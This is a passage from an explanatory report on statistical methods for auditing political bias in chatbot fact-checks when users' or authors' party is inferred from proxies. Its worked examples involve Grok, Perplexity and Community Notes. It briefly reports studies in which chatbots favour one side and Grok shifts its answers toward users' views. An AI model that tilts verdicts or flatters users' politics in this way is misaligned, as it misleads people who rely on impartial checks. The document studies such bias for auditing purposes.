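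| How people get a party label | Correct labels | "Republicans" who share untrustworthy links | "Democrats" who share untrustworthy links | Measured gap | Measured gap if 20% of both parties shared them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True party | 100% | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 0 |
| True party, with random errors | 80% | 28% | 22% | 6 points | 0 |
| Shared links | 95% | 36% | 11% | 25 points | 16 points |

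The labels built from links are more accurate than those with random errors, but they make the measured gap more than twice the true one, and they produce a 16-point gap where none exists. The 100 mislabelled Democrats all share untrustworthy links, so the errors move people who share such links from one group to the other.

The Grok study assigns a party both to the people who ask for checks and to the people who wrote the posts, and random errors affect both sets of labels. These errors would make both the difference between Grok's and Perplexity's users and the gap in verdicts look smaller. However, if the labels for post authors depended on what they post, the gap in verdicts could be too large.

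### Which posts get checked

Even with perfect labels and a perfect judge, the gap can come from which posts users ask about. For example, each party might write 1,000 posts, 100 of them false. Users might ask Grok about 40 false posts from each party, along with 40 true posts by Republicans and 120 true posts by Democrats. Grok would then correctly rate as false half of the Republican posts it checked but only a quarter of the Democratic ones, even though both parties wrote the same number of false posts.

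Users ask about Republicans' posts more often, but that alone doesn't raise the share of those posts rated false. It would do so only if users were better at spotting false posts from Republicans than from Democrats, or more inclined to question true posts by Democrats.

The selection of posts also varies within X. *Request a Note* (2025) studied 98,685 posts on which users had requested a Community Note. It found that users requested notes on more posts by Democrats, while contributors more often wrote notes on posts by Republicans. An audit based on requests would therefore start from a different mix of posts than one based on notes.

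The party mentioned in a statement is a poor proxy for the party of the person who made it. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) found that, among statements that professional American fact-checkers chose to check, false ones were 88.1% more likely than true ones to mention Democrats. This does not show that Democrats make more false statements, because a false statement that mentions a Democrat may be an attack by a Republican.

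Community Notes and Grok mostly judge different posts. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok and found limited overlap between the posts users asked about and those with Community Notes. Wack and Warren found that only 3.3% of 29,294 posts users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026 displayed a note. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts it judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true, so the two systems tended to agree about which posts were misleading, though most posts Grok judged false displayed no note.

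Grok was probably not just repeating displayed notes. It usually answered within about a minute, and only 55 of the 968 posts with a displayed note had one before a user first asked Grok about the post. This makes the agreement somewhat stronger evidence, although Grok and the note writers may have relied on the same news reports.

### Whether the bots lean

Bias against Republicans could explain their higher rate of "false" verdicts, but there is evidence that Grok leans the other way. McDonald and Miller's *Alarming study finds top chatbots more likely to repeat falsehoods* (2026) reports on a test in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were more likely to accept political falsehoods from the left, while Grok skewed right. In another study, Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 election races, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk*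 (2026).

A bot that favours Republicans would probably rate their posts too leniently, so the true gap would be larger than the gap in Grok's verdicts. But both tests are from 2026, and Grok's verdicts in the larger study are from 2025. A lean in voting advice also may not carry over to fact-checks. Grok's recommendations seemed to depend heavily on web searches, since it refused to choose a candidate in 27 of 30 cases without web access. Searches for a fact-check may lead it to different sources.

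Both bots rated Republican posts inaccurate more often, which is better evidence than either result alone, especially since one bot attracts mostly Republican users and the other mostly Democrats. The bots could still share a bias if they learned from similar text or cite the same outlets.

Comparing bots with human judgements doesn't remove the problem of bias, because the humans may be biased too. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models had to predict the ratings that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact gave to more than 6,000 claims. A model would score higher if it reproduced any partisan bias in those ratings. Community Notes is another source of human judgements, and bots sometimes disagree with it. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill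 the Gap?*, reports that Grok and Perplexity judged true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading.

The evidence for a real difference in behaviour is still fairly strong. Results from Republican-only panels, Community Notes, two rival bots and the links shared by politicians whose party is known all show a difference in the same direction. If there were no difference in what people post, several different errors would all have to lean the same way to produce these results. The size of the difference is much less certain, and none of these results rules out some additional bias in the bots.

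### Tests that would separate the explanations

Auditors can separate treatment from behaviour by holding one of them fixed. The most direct way is to find the same claim posted by accounts from both parties. People often copy slogans, screenshots and headlines, so a large collection of posts should contain many matching pairs.

If Grok rated 60% of checked Republican posts and 40% of checked Democratic posts false, the overall gap would be 20 points. On claims that both sides posted, the rates might be 51% and 49%. The author's party would then account for about 2 points of the overall gap, assuming it has the same effect on other claims, and differences in what the posts said would account for the other 18.

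Bias could still account for some of those 18 points. A bot that ignores who wrote a claim but wrongly rejects claims popular among Republicans would pass this test. To detect this bias, auditors need equally well-supported claims that favour different sides, such as accurate statements that unemployment rose under a Republican governor and under a Democratic one.

The other explanations require changes to the sample or the labels:

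| Test | What a remaining gap would show |
|---|---|
| Show the bot the same post with the author's name and profile swapped at random | The bot reacts to who is posting |
| Give it matched claims that favour opposite parties and are equally well supported | The bot reacts to whom a claim helps |
| Have it check a random sample of each party's posts | Users' choice of posts is not the whole explanation |
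| Use party registration or self-reports to label the authors | Labels inferred from posts, links or follows are not the whole explanation |
| Have Democrats and Republicans ask about the same post | The gap does not depend only on who asks |

The last test matters because Grok's users are mostly Republicans and Perplexity's mostly Democrats. In Timoneda's scripted conversations, Grok's answers on abortion moved toward conservative users' views. If Grok also adapts its fact-checks to the user, a false claim could get a milder verdict when a Republican asks about it. Comparing all Grok's verdicts with all Perplexity's would then partly measure differences between their users, even if both checked the same posts.

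Auditors could run most of these tests on accounts with known party registration, without inferring anyone's politics. They would have fewer authors to study, and people whom researchers can match to voter files differ from other users. But an unusual sample of authors would bias a comparison of identical posts less than a comparison of everything members of the two parties post, because identical posts make the same claim whoever wrote them.

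## Correcting, bounding and reporting label error

Auditors who have to infer people's groups can often work out how much wrong labels changed the result. The most reliable way is to find out the true groups of a random sample of people. If they can't do that, they can use error rates measured elsewhere, compare several proxies, or report a range of possible gaps.

### Dividing by the attenuation factor

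If label errors are non-differential, dividing a measured difference in means by the attenuation factor recovers the true difference. For example, if two groups are the same size, the measured gap is 5.6 points and 78% of the labels in each group are right, the factor is 0.56 and the corrected gap is 10 points. An auditor who wrongly believes that 90% are right will use a factor of 0.80 and report a gap of 7 points.

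The factor is also subject to sampling error. If an auditor checks 200 labels and finds 78% correct, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The factor could then range from 0.45 to 0.67, and the corrected gap from 8.3 to 12.6 points, before counting the sampling error in the gap itself.

The factor has to come from the audited population, because predictive values change with the sizes of the groups. If conservatives are only a tenth of the audited users, a true 10-point gap appears as 2.5 points, and dividing by 0.56, the factor from the balanced test, gives only 4.5. If the method still labels 78% of each group correctly, the auditor can first work out how many conservatives there really are:

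true share = (labelled share − false-label rate) / (correct-label rate − false-label rate)

Here 27.6% of users carry the conservative label. Since 78% of conservatives get it correctly and 22% of liberals get it by mistake, the true share of conservatives is (0.276 − 0.22) / (0.78 − 0.22), or 10%. The correct predictive values can be calculated from that share. But if the accuracy figure comes from people who are easier to label, such as users with partisan profiles, the error rates are wrong and this calculation doesn't correct them.

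Dividing doesn't work for a gap between two distances, as the earlier examples showed. The auditor has to undo the mixing in each group's answers first and calculate the distances afterwards. If v1 and v0 are the predictive values of labels A and B, then for each answer option

true share in A = (v0 × share among those labelled A − (1 − v1) × share among those labelled B) / (v1 + v0 − 1)

In the earlier three-option example, 44% of people labelled A and 26% of people labelled B chose the first option, and both predictive values were 0.8. The formula gives (0.8 × 0.44 − 0.2 × 0.26) / 0.6, or 50%, which is the correct share for group A. The formula can also show that an assumed error rate is wrong. With predictive values of 0.6, it would give −10% as the share of group A that chose the last option, which is impossible, so the labels must be more accurate than that.

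None of these methods works when the errors are differential. In the insurance data that Xin and colleagues studied, the true gap between Black and White voters' premiums was $2.66. Mixing alone would have reduced the measured gap to 0.645 times that amount, but the gap by inferred race was $3.42. Dividing $3.42 by 0.645 to correct for mixing gives $5.30, about twice the true gap, so the correction makes the overestimate larger.

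### Checking a random subsample

An auditor who can get reference labels for some people doesn't have to assume anything about the errors. The basic idea is easiest to see when the auditor has inferred the outcome instead of the group. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

corrected average = average proxy score in the large sample − average of (proxy score − reference score) in the checked sample

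Suppose a language model labels 30% of 50,000 chatbot answers as slanted. People and the model then both label 500 other answers, drawn at random from the same source. The model labels 31% of these as slanted and the people 24%, so the model overstates slant by 7 points and the corrected figure for the 50,000 answers is 23%.

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / number checked + variance of the proxy scores / number unchecked)

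If the judge wrongly flagged 9% of the checked answers and missed 2%, the margin is 2.9 points. With the 500 human judgements alone, it would be 3.7 points. A more accurate proxy makes the first term smaller and the estimate more precise, but an inaccurate proxy doesn't bias the estimate.

In an audit with proxy labels, though, the auditor has inferred the group. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, cover this case with an estimator called Predict-Then-Debias. Applied to a gap between two groups, it is

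corrected gap = proxy gap among unchecked people + (reference gap − proxy gap, both among checked people)

In the hypothetical audit of tone described earlier, a classifier labelled 30% of angry liberals as conservative and so created a false gap of 0.06. Suppose the dataset has 100,000 writers, and the auditor asks a random 1,000 of them about their politics. Among these 1,000, the gap is 0.066 by proxy label and 0.008 by their own answers. Among the other 99,000, the proxy gap is 0.061. The corrected gap is 0.061 + (0.008 − 0.066), or 0.003, with a 95% margin of about 0.013. Using only the 1,000 answers would also avoid the bias, but the margin would be 0.025. Dividing by the attenuation factor would have made the false gap bigger.

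A very poor proxy can add more noise than it removes. Kluger and colleagues therefore multiply both proxy gaps by a weight estimated from the data. The weight is close to zero when the proxy carries no information, which leaves only the reference gap. In large samples, the resulting interval is no wider than the one from the checked people alone.

They tested the method on housing data by estimating how prices vary with income, road density and the brightness of lights at night. They had true values for 1,500 places. For another 38,500, they had estimates of lights and roads from daytime satellite images. Over 10,000 simulations, treating these estimates as true consistently exaggerated the effect of the lights. Using only the 1,500 places gave the right answer on average, but the results varied so much that they were sometimes further from the truth than the exaggerated ones. The combined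 estimate was also right on average and varied less.

Prediction-powered inference also works when group membership is inferred, if the audit needs only a simple gap between group means. A group's mean score is the average of membership times score, divided by the average of membership, and the auditor can correct each average separately. Regressions are harder. Kluger and colleagues point out that PPI++, a popular later version of the method, can lose its guarantee when the inferred variable is one of the predictors.

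*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced a related method, design-based supervised learning. The paper shows that using proxy labels uncorrected leads to substantial bias and invalid confidence intervals, even when 80% to 90% of the labels are right. The method replaces each proxy value with a corrected one:

corrected value = proxy value + (reference value − proxy value) / probability of being checked

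The second term applies only to people the auditor checked. If everyone has a 10% chance of being checked, each error the auditor finds counts ten times, because it stands for itself and about nine similar errors among people who weren't checked.

The method was designed for inferred outcomes, but *LLMs for Social Science*, a set of lecture slides, notes that it also works for inferred predictors. To estimate a simple gap, the auditor can correct each person's membership. In the original version of the tone audit, 1,150 writers carry the conservative label, but 150 of them are angry liberals. A 10% sample should find about 15 of these liberals, and each one found gets a corrected conservative membership of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1, or −9. The sum of the memberships falls from 1,150 to 1,000, the true number of conservatives, and the weighted average score rises from 0.574 to the correct 0.6.

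### Why the sample has to be random

These methods assume that label errors among the people checked are typical of those among everyone else. If the auditor in the tone example invites volunteers and no mislabelled liberal replies, all the labels in the checked sample will be right. The correction will then be zero, and the false gap will remain, with a confidence interval that looks trustworthy. Users who state their party in a profile are a poor reference sample for the same reason.

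A random sample can include some people with higher probability than others. If conservatives are rare, the auditor can check 20% of the people labelled conservative and 5% of the rest, as long as the calculation uses those probabilities. The sample should also include people the proxy didn't label. The difference between the reference gap and the proxy gap then includes selection bias as well as mislabelling, and Predict-Then-Debias corrects both.

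People who did not answer the auditor's questions remain a problem, and so does using the same answers both to train the proxy and to correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that this reuse makes the confidence intervals too narrow. An auditor with 1,000 self-reports could instead use 500 to tune the classifier and the other 500 for the correction.

Reference labels can also be wrong, for example when workers guess people's politics from their tweets. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) adds another level of checking. Two people label each case in the random subsample, and an adjudicator reviews a smaller random part of that subsample. The auditor can give cases on which the two people disagree a higher chance of adjudication, provided the auditor knows each case's chance of being selected.

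Checking labels cannot correct for a badly chosen concept. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that expert annotators also produce wrong labels when their definition is poor, and that the statistical correction then reproduces their mistake. If an auditor corrects every label to match party registration, the estimate will be accurate for registered Republicans but may still be inaccurate for conservatives.

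Privacy law or users' reluctance can also prevent a company from collecting demographic data. Xin and colleagues suggest a possible alternative to inferring race, in which trusted third parties hold people's demographic data and run the comparison without revealing anyone's group to the company.

### Learning the error rates from several proxies

If nobody's true group is available, the pattern of agreement between proxies can still reveal how accurate they are. Suppose three proxies sort people into two groups, each is right equally often in both groups, and their errors are independent. Let c be a proxy's accuracy times two, minus one, so that c is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labels. For any two proxies,

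c of the first × c of the second = 2 × share of people on whom they agree − 1

Three proxies give three such equations with three unknowns. If proxies 1 and 2 agree on 65% of people, 1 and 3 on 62%, and 2 and 3 on 60%, the products are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20. Then c for proxy 1 is √(0.30 × 0.24 / 0.20), or 0.6, so 80% of its labels are right. Proxy 2 is right for 75% of people and proxy 3 for 70%.

*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general version that allows different error rates in each group. The method counts how often each combination of the three labels occurs, solves for the error rates and group sizes, and uses them to correct for the mixing of groups caused by mislabelling. It requires each proxy to be better than guessing and the proxies' errors to be independent of one another within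 each true group.

The second condition is hard to meet. A liberal journalist who covers the Republican Party will follow Republicans, link to conservative sites and write about conservative subjects, so proxies based on follows, links and topics could all mislabel the journalist as conservative. If shared mistakes raise the agreement between proxies 1 and 2 from 65% to 75%, the first proxy's estimated accuracy will be 89% instead of 80%. With groups of equal size, a true gap of 10 points, which the first proxy measures as 6, would then be corrected only to 7.7. Zhu and colleagues suggest a rough statistical test of whether the proxies' labels are independent, but two good proxies should agree with each other because both are usually correct. Without reference labels, an auditor can't easily tell this agreement from shared error.

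Zhu and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a raw proxy estimate can be from the truth. For two groups and non-differential error, it is

error ≤ true gap × (share of wrong labels in one labelled group + share of wrong labels in the other)

They conclude that auditors should trust raw estimates only when the proxy is accurate and the true gap is small. The second condition needs care because, although a small true gap limits the error in points, the estimate still shrinks by the same proportion as it would for a large gap. Their general formula also has a term for differential error, which depends on how common the outcome is and can be large even when the true gap is zero.

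The first test used COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants, and models that predicted who would reoffend. Three tools guessed from names whether each defendant was Black, with an average accuracy of 69%. These guesses were then used to estimate the racial gap in the models' predictions. Across seven models, the raw proxy estimates missed the true gap by 41% to 51% of its size, and estimates weighted by probability missed it by 58% to 67%. The corrected estimates missed it by 11% to 31%, although the three tools probably don't make independent errors, since they use the same names.

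That result came from a "global" version that assumes the same error rates whatever the model predicted. A "local" version allows differential error by estimating separate rates for each prediction. It did worse than the global version on all seven models, and slightly worse than no correction on two of them.

The second test used celebrity photographs, with gender as the group and a smile detector as the model. The researchers used one real gender classifier, with random errors added to its labels, and simulated the other two proxies, which made independence much easier to achieve.

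| Accuracy of the proxies | Raw error | Error after global correction | Error after local correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 7% | 21% | 5% |
| 76% | 30% | 24% | 13% |
| 65% | 51% | 19% | 10% |
| 58% | 78% | 9% | 20% |

The errors are again shares of the true gap. With the most accurate proxies, the global correction nearly tripled the error. An auditor without reference labels would not know which version to use, so this method works better as a check on other results than as the only correction.

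Label error can protect privacy. If auditors deliberately flip 40% of the labels at random, an individual's label reveals very little about that person, but the auditors know the flip rate and can correct for it.

### Bounds when no dataset has both group and outcome

Auditors often have two separate datasets. One records the outcome and the proxy, such as how a chatbot treated users and which links they share. The other records the proxy and the true group, such as a survey that asks people about their links and their politics. Kallus and colleagues prove that these two datasets generally can't determine the gap in outcomes between the true groups, however large the datasets are.

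Take 2,000 chatbot users, half of whom share mostly right-wing links and half mostly left-wing ones. A survey shows that 80% of the first kind of user and 20% of the second are conservative. The auditor also knows how many users had a request refused:

| | Right-wing links | Left-wing links |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Conservatives | 800 | 200 |
| Users refused | 300 | 100 |
| Fewest conservatives who could be among the refused | 100 | 0 |
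| Most conservatives who could be among the refused | 300 | 100 |

Among users with right-wing links, all 300 refusals could have gone to conservatives. At the other extreme, all 200 liberals could be among the refused, which leaves 100 conservatives. In general, for people with the same proxy information,

fewest = members + outcomes − people, or zero if that is negative

most = members or outcomes, whichever is smaller

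Adding the columns shows that 400 people had a request refused. Between 100 and 400 of them were among the 1,000 conservatives, and the rest were among the 1,000 liberals. The refusal rate for conservatives could therefore be anywhere from 20 points lower than the rate for liberals to 40 points higher. Labelling everyone by their links would give a gap of 20 points, and probability weighting would give 12. Both figures are consistent with the data, as is a gap of zero.

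A better proxy narrows the range quickly. If 95% of users with right-wing links and 5% of those with left-wing links are conservative, the gap lies between 10 and 30 points, so conservatives must have been refused more often. The range also shrinks if the proxy predicts the outcome well. In the earlier lending example, the lender approved everybody in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other, so only one gap was possible.

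Kallus and colleagues calculated ranges for racial gaps in approval rates across 14,903 mortgage applications, using the applicant's county, income or both as proxies for race. They compared each racial group's approval rate with that of the other two groups. Every range contained the true gap, but the ranges were "fairly wide" and all included zero. Adding income to county barely narrowed them. Sampling error was small, so more applications would not have narrowed them either.

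The range for income narrowed under the assumption that the relationship between race and approval changes only gradually as income rises. Under that assumption, lenders approved White applicants either more often than Black applicants or about equally often, but the size of any gap was still unclear.

Their other example, which had much better proxies, tested whether an algorithm that recommended high or low doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, identified patients who needed a high dose equally well in each racial group. The proxies included genetic variants that affect the dose and are strongly related to race. With these variants alone, the range showed that the algorithm did worse for Asian patients than for the others. Adding the patients' other medicines showed that it did better for Black patients than for the rest combined. But comparing White and Black patients directly still didn't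 show clearly which group it did better for.

Stronger assumptions can reduce the range to a single number. Probability weighting does this by assuming that group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxy information. BIRDiE, a method Xin and colleagues describe, instead assumes that surname and outcome are unrelated among people with the same race, location and other recorded traits. That assumption could be reasonable for a chatbot that never sees users' surnames, but not for one that does. Xin and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of American tax audits by Elzayn and colleagues, which used bounds to report racial disparities.

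Bounds can still be wrong. In the example above, they depend on the survey's figure of 80%. If the survey's respondents differ from the chatbot's users, the true gap could lie outside the range.

### How unusual would the mislabelled people have to be?

Bounds allow for every possible pattern of label error, including very unlikely ones. In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor calculates how strong a pattern of error would have to be to reduce the gap to zero, then judges whether error that strong is plausible.

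Suppose a model scores 0.66 on average with 1,000 people labelled liberal and 0.60 with 1,000 people labelled conservative. The overall average is 0.63. Assume that some people labelled conservative are really liberals and that there are no errors in the other direction. If the true gap is zero, the mislabelled liberals must average

overall average − (overall average − average of those labelled conservative) / share of conservative labels that are wrong

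| Share of conservative labels that are wrong | Average score of mislabelled liberals that would erase the gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.48 |
| 30% | 0.53 |

Whether these averages are plausible depends on how the auditor made the labels. In the tone audit, the model scored 0.8 with calm writers and 0.4 with angry ones, so no group could average less than 0.4. Wrong labels could not explain the whole gap if they made up 10% of the conservative group, but at 20% they could if four-fifths of the mislabelled liberals were angry. That share is quite possible with a classifier that treats anger as a sign of conservatism, but it would be a surprising coincidence with labels from party registration.

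An auditor who expects errors in both directions has to vary two averages instead of one, and smaller differences can then eliminate the gap. The analysis also needs an estimate of how many labels are wrong. An auditor without one can report the whole table so that readers can apply their own estimates.

### Reweighting for people without labels

Auditors can partly correct for missing labels by giving more weight to the kinds of people whom the method usually misses. Suppose the method labels 80% of frequent posters and 20% of occasional ones. Each labelled person gets a weight of 1 divided by their chance of having a label, so frequent posters get a weight of 1.25 and occasional posters get 5.

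If a group has 1,000 frequent posters and 1,000 occasional ones, the method labels 800 of the frequent posters and 200 of the occasional ones. If frequent posters score 0.4 and occasional ones 0.6, the unweighted average is 0.44 and the weighted average is 0.50, which is correct. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 640 by the formula given earlier.

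This works only if labelled and unlabelled people are alike once the auditor accounts for the recorded traits. Slides from NBER, an American economics research organisation, identify this as the key assumption when researchers use a checked sample to correct the data for everyone else. It often fails for political labels. An occasional poster who follows six politicians is probably more partisan than one who follows none. If the labelled occasional posters also score 0.4, weighting leaves the average at 0.4, although the other 800 could score much higher. If the method never labels people who ignore politics, the auditor has nobody from that group to give extra weight to.

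An auditor who has labels for only some people can ask a small random sample of the others about their politics. Even 100 answers would show whether the unlabelled people resemble the labelled ones, which reweighting the existing data cannot show.

### What to report

Readers can do few of these calculations unless auditors publish the necessary figures. Some recent audits publish part of them. The Community Notes study reported its main ratio under three methods of labelling authors, and Pipal and colleagues distinguished error due to missing labels from error due to wrong ones. Results under another labelling method are especially useful when a language model assigns the labels. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, found that without a validation sample, the choice of model or prompt can change the estimates dramatically.

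An audit with proxy labels should report:

- the concept that the label stands for, such as party registration or self-described ideology, and the claim it is meant to support;
- coverage in each group, estimated from a sample with known groups if necessary;
- the thresholds for assigning a label, and the results under stricter and looser ones;
- who was in the validation sample, how the auditors chose them and how they differ from the audited people;
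- error rates for each group and, within each group, for people with different outcomes, because an overall accuracy of 92.5% can hide the fact that 30% of angry liberals have the wrong label;
- the result under a second proxy that uses different information, such as follows instead of wording.
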